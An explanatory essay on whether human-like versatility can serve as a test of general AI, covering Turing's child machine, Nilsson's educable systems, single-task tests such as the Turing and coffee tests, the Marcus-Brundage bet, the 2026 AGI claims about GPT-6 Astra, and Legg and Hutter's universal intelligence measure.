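# Versatility as a test of general AI: can human-like breadth from ordinary teaching be specified and measured?

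## What the versatility criterion says

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system with the breadth of ability that people have, rather than skill in one or a few areas. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s. At that time, some researchers felt that their colleagues had settled for machines that mastered single tasks, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

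Many definitions of general AI depend on versatility, the range of different tasks a system can do or learn to do, regardless of how well it does any one of them. Under the versatility criterion, a machine counts as a general AI if, with about as much teaching as a person ordinarily gets, it can learn to do about as wide a range of unrelated tasks as a person can, and do them about as well. The criterion includes a range of tasks, a limit on teaching and a standard of performance, but applying it also requires a method of measurement.

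The range is hard to define because no single person covers it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, points out that some people are better at chess and weaker at tennis, and that very few are equally good at everything. But most people have the potential to learn many different jobs. A school-leaver could probably train as a paralegal, a tour guide or a repairer of small engines, though nobody trains for every job. So a tester has to decide whether the machine must be able to learn any one of the tasks or must eventually be able to do all of them, which no person can.

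Some definitions don't limit how much teaching a system can receive. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information". Read literally, this would include a machine that needs a thousand engineers to work for ten years on each new task. That machine would fail if teaching were limited to an ordinary person's schooling.

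The standard of performance can change the verdict just as much. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which the lowest grade of AGI requires a system to equal or slightly beat an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Scientific American reports that ChatGPT and Gemini already qualified by that standard. The proposal did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow, or how to establish the human level of skill. These measurement questions are hard because nobody can test a machine on everything people do, so a tester has to pick a sample of tasks and infer from it how the machine would perform on the rest.

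### Turing's child machine

The idea of educating a machine goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1947 he said that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience" (Proudfoot, 2017). Turing (1950) developed the idea at the end of the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning both. He doubted that playing the game well would take more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wanted a quicker way to produce them than writing them by hand, because at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years, even if they threw nothing away.

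Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. One could therefore program a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster.

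Turing assumed, "as a first approximation", that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. This is an early form of the limit on teaching, although he offered it as an estimate of the work, not as a rule the machine had to satisfy. The estimate covers only education and leaves out the child's other experience, such as looking at things, handling them and playing outside lessons.

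Turing thought a machine's lessons could differ from a child's. A machine without legs cannot go out and fill the coal scuttle, but he took the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He argued that the machine also needs a language in which to take instructions, because a teacher who can only reward and punish can pass on no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments given.

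Turing saw education only as a way one might build a machine that could play the imitation game, which was his test. The idea that teachability is a goal in its own right came later.

### Nilsson's educable systems

For decades most research went into programs for particular activities. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), a lecture text by the computer scientist John McCarthy, calls that work worthwhile but argues that general AI, which could tackle any problem a human can, also needs attention. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), the Stanford AI researcher Nils Nilsson similarly complained of a long shift from general problem-solving toward programs with narrow expertise, though he thought a shift back was beginning. He expected the new general programs to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

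Nilsson's best-known formulation dates from 2005, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes it as a practical goal for the field. Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would imply the automation of most tasks people do for pay, and he proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do acceptably. He argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate system for each job. These systems would start from built-in abilities that he described as minimal, although extensive.

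The best argument for preferring an educable system to a large collection of special ones comes from a challenge that Nilsson set in 1996 and repeats in Nilsson (2010), *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. The challenge was to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building. The robot would have to do any task that people might reasonably expect of something with its sensors and limbs, or learn the task from instruction, with no further programming. It would also have to work for a year without returning to the factory. Nilsson did not think the builders could anticipate every request. If he was right, no collection of ready-made programs would be large enough, and the robot would have to learn some of its work from the people in the building.

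Adams and colleagues list the same condition first among their requirements for a general system, that new tasks must not require reprogramming. Their counterexample is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Adapting Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre work would have required engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score relevant data by hand. They compare this to a person needing brain surgery before each new type of task.

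Nilsson was less sure that education would work than that it was worth trying. Nilsson (2008), in the slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, listed it as one of six approaches, alongside imitating the brain and simulating evolution, and left open which would succeed. In his 2010 book he thought that machines might first need some abilities that children have before anyone could teach them as we teach people. He borrowed a list from the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. This is a good deal more than Turing's nearly blank notebook. The more a machine has built in, the less its later progress owes to the teaching, and that complicates any comparison with a human pupil. (The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has since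 given "educability" a formal meaning of its own.)

### The well-educated adult

The word "versatility" comes from a more recent paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility means the breadth of a person's skills, and proficiency means their depth. The definition covers only mental abilities, leaving out motor skill and touch. It compares the AI with the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not with everything that all such people know between them. The paper takes its list of abilities from psychological tests of people and turns an AI's results into a percentage score.

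In this definition, the human in the comparison is the one who is educated, and there is no longer any limit on how the machine acquires its abilities. Learning still counts, because one of the ten abilities is the long-term storage of new information. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for specifying exactly which humans it uses as a reference, but finds it unclear whether a machine that performs only when prompted would pass.

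Other critics object to using humans as the standard at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the definition is inconsistent because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is an ill-defined comparison class, and that people do well mainly on the tasks their environment and culture have prepared them for. People routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, for example, which is trivial for a machine.

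Part of this objection is fairly easy to answer. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, concedes that human intelligence is not universal but argues that generality comes in degrees, and that a person's ability to learn and solve new problems is still immensely more general than Deep Blue's. That is enough for the versatility criterion, which compares a machine with people and doesn't claim that people can do everything. The complaint about the comparison class is harder to dismiss. "A person" could mean an average adult, a graduate or a trained professional, and whether a given machine meets the criterion may depend on which is meant.

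### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the systems in current arguments about general AI are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many now handle images and sound as well. In pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, developers adjust the values until the network is good at predicting an enormous body of text. The model learns most of its general knowledge at this stage, before anyone gives it a particular task.

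A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. For tasks with many steps, they usually run the model in a harness, which is software that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated test of reasoning may measure memory instead. Mitchell makes a related complaint in Scientific American that models' scores on the bar exam and other standardized tests do not distinguish a model that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly.

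### Proficiency, competence and learning

When people call a system "general", they may mean that it is proficient at some very hard task, that it is competent across many tasks at a given moment, or that it can learn new ones. These are easy to confuse because they usually occur together to some degree in an educated adult, but they can also occur separately.

A chess grandmaster may be bad at tennis, and machines can be at least as uneven. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but Adams and colleagues note that its skill was of little use for any other kind of problem until people reprogrammed much of the system.

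Broad competence does not guarantee learning either. When Hendrycks and colleagues assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nearly full marks for general knowledge. For long-term memory storage it got zero. GPT-5 could pick up some new rules within a session, and it scored 7 out of 10 on reasoning about novel problems, but what it picked up did not last. Nilsson's office robot could not have kept its job for a year on those terms, since its colleagues would have had to keep teaching it the same errands. The result belongs to a 2025 model and is no guide to later ones. The human parallel is severe anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories after an injury. Someone with this condition may keep a lifetime's language and general knowledge and be unable to retain the name of a new doctor. (The separation is not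 complete, as such patients can often still learn some physical skills.)

Young children show the opposite pattern. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes them in Scientific American as flexible and fast learners but poor long-term planners, and there is much else they cannot do yet. Turing's child machine was also supposed to be able to learn a lot but do very little at first. He says he experimented with one and taught it a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

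The criterion is about learning tasks, so a test of what a machine can already do gives only indirect evidence of whether it meets the criterion. A person's skills are fairly good evidence of an ability to learn, because an adult who can cook, keep accounts and speak two languages must have learned to do so within one lifetime and with limited help. A language model may have been trained on thousands of worked examples of each task, so the same skills are weaker evidence of how it would handle a task it wasn't trained on. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) draws this distinction between skill at particular tasks and generality, and holds that a truly general agent would have to be able to learn new tasks that nobody specified in advance.

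*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* goes further and would drop breadth of performance from the definition. It argues that no system with finite resources can match or beat people at everything, whereas a definition based on learning has a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. This seems too optimistic about the metric, because timing a machine's adaptation requires knowing which tasks are new to it and how much of the adapting it did itself. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, grants that large models already cover a very wide range of tasks, but points out that people still choose the prompts, the further training and the material a model looks up for each new task, so the human "has been moved, not removed". The same problem arises when engineers write a harness for one benchmark, since some of the score may reflect their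 work.

Several questions must be settled before anyone can say whether a machine meets the criterion. Which tasks make up the human range, and who chooses the sample to test? How much teaching may the machine have, and does pretraining count toward it? If practice at one task improves a machine's performance on another, how different must the two be for this to count as transfer, the carrying over of learning between tasks? And what can we conclude from a score on the tested tasks about all the tasks left out?

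## Tests that infer breadth from one demanding task or a short list

Instead of sampling many tasks, some researchers have looked for a single task so demanding that only a broadly capable system could do it. If such a task exists, a tester can skip the rest. The reasoning runs:

1. Any system that succeeds at the task has broad ability.
2. This system succeeds at the task.
3. Therefore this system has broad ability.

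A tester can check whether a system succeeds by watching it. Premise 1, the breadth premise, is harder to establish because it covers every system that anyone might build, including systems built only for that task. The premise seems plausible because people who can do something very difficult can usually do many easier things too, but a machine may get the same result in a different way.

### The failure of the chess test

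In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of an ultra-intelligent machine. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes both as a reason for humility about tests of general AI.

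Newell and his colleagues saw how the breadth premise might fail. They wrote that there could be a device that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, one that played excellent chess by quite different means and taught us little about how people think. They saw no sign of such a device, but Deep Blue later roughly fit the description. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had tuned for chess. It succeeded without broad ability, so the breadth premise was false for chess.

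A defender of these tests can make the weaker claim that passing makes broad ability likely. How likely depends on how often narrow systems pass. Suppose a tester gives a system a 10% chance of being broadly capable and expects a broadly capable system to pass 90% of the time. A pass raises the chance of breadth to about 91% if only 1% of narrow systems pass, but to only about 17% if half of them do. In the 1950s nobody knew how to build a narrow system that played chess well, so chess looked like a strong test. It became a weak one as engineers worked on chess directly.

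Announcing a test encourages that kind of work. Rohrer observes in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that researchers get more eye-catching results and more attention from funders if they narrow the range of tasks and build in knowledge of them. MIRI gives the self-driving car as an example, which someone in the 1960s might well have taken as a sign of general AI. Google's engineers made the problem easier by precisely mapping almost every road before the car drove on it.

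### The Turing test

The imitation game is harder to prepare for, because the judge can ask about anything. Turing's sample questions included requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In effect, each judge draws a small sample from an enormous range of tasks, and the builder does not see that sample in advance. This makes the breadth premise much more believable than it was for chess, provided the judges ask varied questions.

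Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. People often treat this as the pass mark. The Loebner Prize, a competition that began in 1990, planned a harder version for its top award of $100,000. MIRI expected that a program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation and also interpret sound and pictures to win it. By 2013 no program had won even the $25,000 second prize. Rohrer objects that the test gives only a pass or a fail, which helps little in comparing systems that are far from passing. He suggests comparing machines with people of different ages instead.

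A program built only for small talk could pass if the judges never asked for anything harder. A versatile person, such as a nurse who also repairs cars and keeps a shop's accounts, could fail if she wrote the judges' language so stiffly that they took her for the machine. A broadly capable machine would also fail if it admitted it was a machine.

Language models now do well at short, text-only versions of the imitation game. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares proposed tests with the results of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The paper's evidence on the imitation game comes from earlier GPT models, not from a trial of Astra. Success in a short text conversation would not show whether a model can pass the longer Loebner version.

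### The coffee test and the robot college student

In a 2007 interview with *PC World*, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues turned this into a test in 2012. The robot has to go into an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do, find the coffee in the cabinet and so on. It either passes or fails, and the wording MIRI quotes doesn't specify a time limit or a number of houses.

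The unfamiliar house makes this test demanding, because the robot has to cope with a layout its builders have never seen. But the task is always to make coffee, so a company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens until it succeeded in nearly all of them and could do nothing else. A paralysed physicist who speaks four languages would fail the test despite being far more versatile than that robot.

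Goertzel's robot college student test, also from 2012, is much more demanding. A robot must enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the human students and earn a degree. The university grades the robot using its usual coursework and exams. This test is closer to the versatility criterion than the other single-task tests because it involves learning several subjects from ordinary teaching. However, it does not limit what the robot knows when it enrols. A system already trained on the textbooks and past papers could graduate without learning anything from the classes. The test would also fail many versatile people, such as a farmer who can mend machinery, treat animals and run a business but cannot write essays.

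MIRI listed its tests in what it considered increasing order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot student and Nilsson's employment test. That order looks wrong for language models, which can answer many university exam questions but cannot physically make coffee. Scientific American connects this with Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. According to Mitchell, common definitions of general AI stopped including the physical world when it became clear that machines would continue to have difficulty handling objects. Astra is software, so it would need a robot body to take either of Goertzel's tests as written.

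### The Lovelace test and the Piaget-MacGyver Room

The Lovelace test, a test of originality, is named after the mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed that a machine passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The machine must be able to do this repeatedly, so that a hardware fault does not count.

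This is a poor test of breadth. Developers usually cannot trace how a neural network produced a given output, so a network that only composes piano music might pass. The test does not fit people well, since they have no designers, but a capable adult who does many jobs by standard methods and never invents anything would not meet its intent. The AGI Society also cites evidence from earlier GPT models here.

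Bringsjord and John Licato proposed the Piaget-MacGyver Room in 2012, named after Jean Piaget, the psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops, and MacGyver, a television hero who improvises tools from whatever is at hand. The machine's engineers know in advance what objects the room contains, but not which problem the tester will set with them. To count as generally intelligent, the machine must be able to solve any test that can be built from those objects.

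The word "any" makes the room test much more demanding than the coffee test, and it means a tester can never fully confirm a pass, only sample some problems and look for a failure. If the room contains a pencil and paper, the tester could set an unsolved problem in mathematics, which every versatile person would fail. If the tester sets only practical puzzles, engineers who know the objects could build a machine that uses them cleverly but is useless outside the room. So the result depends heavily on what is in the room and who sets the problems. Astra would need a robot body or a simulated room to attempt the test.

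### The ten Marcus-Brundage tasks

A short list of tasks can reduce the risk that a system passes with one trick. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, sets out a bet on ten tasks between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Both agree that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI is general.

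They grade the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by working with a non-expert.
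- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement; translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges, whom both sides must accept, has broad discretion in deciding the result. The judges ask whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but builders may do some tailoring for individual tasks. For the mathematical task, a later clarification suggests testing the system on 20 papers from different fields and requiring it to succeed on all of them. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

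Only six of the ten tasks are at the ordinary or expert level, so a system has to do at least two of the four hardest to reach the threshold of eight. By the bet's own grading, an ordinary adult would manage about four, so nearly every versatile person would fail. The test therefore measures proficiency to a large extent, and breadth less than its ten tasks suggest.

A system could also pass without being able to learn new video games or make scientific discoveries. If it could do everything else on the list, it would score exactly eight, mostly by being extremely good at reading and writing. Yet the video game task is the only one that explicitly requires the system to learn an unfamiliar activity quickly, which is what the versatility criterion is about. And if engineers may spend ten weeks adapting a system to each task, they do some of the learning for it.

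The bet is still open in December 2026. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, records Marcus's 2025 prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang therefore had a commercial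 reason to make the claim, though the article adds that this does not make it false.

Neither man named a test. The AGI Society says that neither gave a definition either, but The Next Web says Brockman used the one in OpenAI's charter. The Next Web gives that definition as systems generally smarter than humans, while Scientific American quotes the charter as saying "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Either definition would still need a way to measure whether a system meets it.

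Brockman came closer to a criterion before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it never came. For him the real question was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. This is close to Nilsson's idea of an educable system, but Brockman did not say how many kinds of task the system would have to learn, or how quickly.

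Huang had made a similar claim in March, that time in response to a test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered "I think it's now", then noted that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Fortune adds that few AI researchers accept this definition, which is narrower than most. This is another single-task test, and counterexamples are easy to find. A program that happened to produce one hugely popular app could pass, and most versatile people have never founded a billion-dollar company.

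The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, holds that no generally accepted empirical test of general AI exists, so on 10 September it published a comparison of Astra's results across many proposed tests. The results are uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society takes such results as evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others. It does not treat a high score on one benchmark as settling whether Astra is general AI, and notes that ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, warns against reading a near-perfect score there as proof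 of AGI.

Marcus had objected to this kind of inference before Astra appeared. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that such claims confuse benchmark scores, which builders can often game, with real-world flexibility.

The AGI Society also distinguishes evidence about Astra from evidence about OpenAI's systems as a group. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. If it holds, it is good evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but only the translation and checking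 are evidence about Astra. On the Marcus-Brundage list, the discovery would be credited to one model and the translation of the proof to another. Abilities split between two models do not give either one the versatility of a person who has both.

OpenAI could reply that it might join the models into a single product, and Nilsson did expect general programs to use specialised ones as tools. But MIRI argued in 2013, discussing a hypothetical "Kludge AI", that joining many narrow programs does not by itself let the result solve arbitrary problems or carry learning from one field to another. The combination would have to take a new task from a user and work out what to do with it, without an engineer choosing the right model each time, and separate feats by separate models do not show that it could.

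Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus then pointed to the ten tasks. In the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, however, gleem quotes him as writing that multiple reports suggested the model itself, Astra, was "a genuine advance".

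Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than general AI. That seems right for the hardest four. If Marcus meant the list as a set of requirements, as Forrester reads it, the logic also has a gap. Under the bet, a system that does eight of the tasks is probably general. That doesn't imply that a general system would do eight, and almost no person could. So a low score would leave Huang's claim unproved but wouldn't refute it.

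Forrester concludes that general AI has arrived but is "barely competent". However, a system could meet the first of the four stages in Forrester's standard and still be narrow. That stage requires a system to carry out related tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions, but the system needs to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester also concedes that what Astra learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games was lost when the run ended.

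In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. A long and varied list of such tasks would seriously undermine the claim that Astra has human-like breadth, but one or two would be weak evidence against it, since versatile people also have surprising gaps.

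## Which tasks make up the human range

To compare a machine's breadth with a person's, a tester needs to know which tasks belong to the human range. "The tasks humans can do" could mean what one person can do, what one person could learn to do, or what all people can do between them. The same machine can pass a test based on one reading and fail a test based on another.

### One person or everyone

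Suppose a village has three workers and six trades. Ana does bookkeeping and translation, Ben does plumbing and baking, and Chloe does programming and tutoring. With ordinary training, each worker could learn all but one of the trades. Ana is allergic to flour and can't bake, Ben is hopeless at languages and can't translate, and Chloe has a bad back and can't do plumbing. A machine can already do bookkeeping, translation and programming. It could learn tutoring with the same training as a person, but it can't learn plumbing or baking because it has no body.

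| Reading of "the tasks humans can do" | Human range | Machine's range | Verdict on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one person can do now | 2 trades | 3 trades | More versatile than a person |
| What one person could do after training | 5 trades | 4 trades | Slightly less versatile than a person |
| What all three people can do now | 6 trades | 3 trades | Covers half of the human range |

It also matters which person the tester picks. The machine can do everything that Ana does and nothing that Ben does.

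People who define general AI interpret the human range differently, often without saying how. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the machine with one well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described general AI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). Taken literally, that covers the combined abilities of all humans. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, review nine definitions and complain that many leave open "what tasks?" and "which people?". One of the nine, from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, requires a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

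Shanahan's wording is the closest to the versatility criterion, but it refers to what a person could learn, which is the hardest range to establish. A tester can watch Ana keep accounts, but nobody trains one person in every trade to see which she would fail at. The evidence has to come from people who changed careers, or from how many trainees of each kind finish their courses.

The difference between learning any one task and learning all of them matters here too. Ana could learn any one of three new trades in a few years, but learning all three might take her decades, and she would lose some of her skill in the first while studying the third. A developer can copy a machine and teach each copy a different trade. If all the copies count as one system, it could cover a wider range than any person, even if each copy learned no better than Ana. A tester who wants a comparison with one person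 should teach all the trades to a single copy, or compare the copies with a team.

### Standards, bodies and future tasks

Whichever reading we choose, we still need a standard of performance. The average adult sets a very low one for specialist tasks. Most adults can't translate a page of Basque, for example, so a machine that gets a few sentences right would beat the average adult. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem, except at their lowest level, by comparing the machine only with adults who have the skill. They would compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

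That is a sensible standard for any one task, but it becomes extremely demanding over a long list. Ana keeps books as well as a typical bookkeeper and translates as well as a typical translator, but she is far worse than a typical plumber, baker or programmer at their work. Nobody matches the typical practitioner at most human tasks, so a machine that did would be far more versatile than any person.

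Whether to include physical tasks can matter even more. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but that general AI doesn't require it, though they allow that a machine might need a body to learn some mental tasks. In the village, leaving out plumbing and baking reduces the list to four trades. The machine can do three of these and could learn the fourth, so after training it would match Ana and Chloe and cover the whole list, both of which it failed to do when the list included plumbing and baking. Perhaps the best policy is to allow the exclusion but state it, by claiming cognitive versatility rather than versatility in general.

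Any list of current tasks also leaves out the tasks that people will take up later. A list from 1950 would not have included fixing a website or flying a drone, but people learned to do both. Morris and colleagues think nobody can list everything a sufficiently general system could do. They want a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks, and they treat the ability to learn new skills as a requirement in its own right. Adams and colleagues had reached a similar view about human abilities. They listed 14 broad areas of competence but called the list intuitive, because cognitive science could not yet support one that was close to complete.

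Even with a complete list, a percentage score would depend on how finely the tester divides the work into tasks. The village machine can currently do three of the six trades, or 50%, including bookkeeping but not plumbing. If the tester splits bookkeeping into ten tasks, such as payroll, invoices and tax returns, the machine can do 12 of 15 tasks, or 80%. If the tester splits plumbing into ten tasks instead, it can do three of 15, or 20%. Both splits are valid, since payroll and invoicing are different tasks, as are clearing a drain and fitting a boiler.

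The versatility criterion requires unrelated tasks, which should discourage such splitting, but the tester still has to decide how different two tasks must be to count separately. Another remedy is to weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, as one can with lists of occupational tasks. Splitting bookkeeping into ten tasks would then leave its weight unchanged, because the hours would add up to the same total. However, a job that employs millions would count for much more than a rare one, even though learning it may add no more to a machine's breadth.

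### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

A more radical solution is to do without a list of human tasks. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, warns that a definition may be imprecise if words like "broad" play a large part in it, because people can interpret them as they like. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to replace such words with mathematics. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It deliberately lists no particular abilities, on the grounds that the necessary ones depend on the task and may include some that people lack. Legg and Hutter then define the intelligence of an agent as follows:

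Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The terms mean:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of noughts and crosses against a particular opponent is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
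- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, meaning the average over any chance events. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
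- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

The weights are necessary because E is infinite, and an unweighted sum could grow without limit. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

This deals with several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to choose the tasks, because E contains every computable environment, or decide how much each one counts, because the formula fixes its weight. The measure also rewards learning, since the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in and has to earn reward while finding out.

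But the score doesn't separate versatility from proficiency. Suppose there are only two environments, one needing 3 bits (a weight of 1/8) and the other 5 bits (a weight of 1/32). A specialist that earns the full reward in the simpler environment and nothing in the other scores 0.125. A generalist that earns 0.8 in both also scores 0.125 (0.1 + 0.025).

Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs may run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that longer calculations get closer to the true value but there is no general way to know how close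 they have come. They also concede that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

The score also depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. For any two general-purpose computers, K can differ by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every environment. This difference doesn't matter for many theoretical purposes, but here a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

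The choice of reference machine can make almost any specialist look intelligent. For example, we could alter an ordinary reference machine so that the one-bit program "1" produces a game of chess, while every other program works as before if it is prefixed with a "0". The altered machine is still a general-purpose computer, but chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/2. A program that always won at chess and could do nothing else would score at least as high as any agent that always lost at chess, however capable that agent was elsewhere. The formula does not rule out this reference machine, although nobody would choose it.

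More natural reference machines have a different problem. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure human-like breadth. Looking after a toddler is an ordinary human task, but a program that simulated a toddler would be extremely long, so the task would have almost no weight. To give everyday human tasks substantial weight, someone would have to design a reference machine on which they had short programs, and that would require the kind of task list the measure was supposed to replace. Relatedly, Adams and colleagues describe human intelligence as biased toward the environments in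 which it develops, and add that nobody has worked out how to define those environments in detail.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

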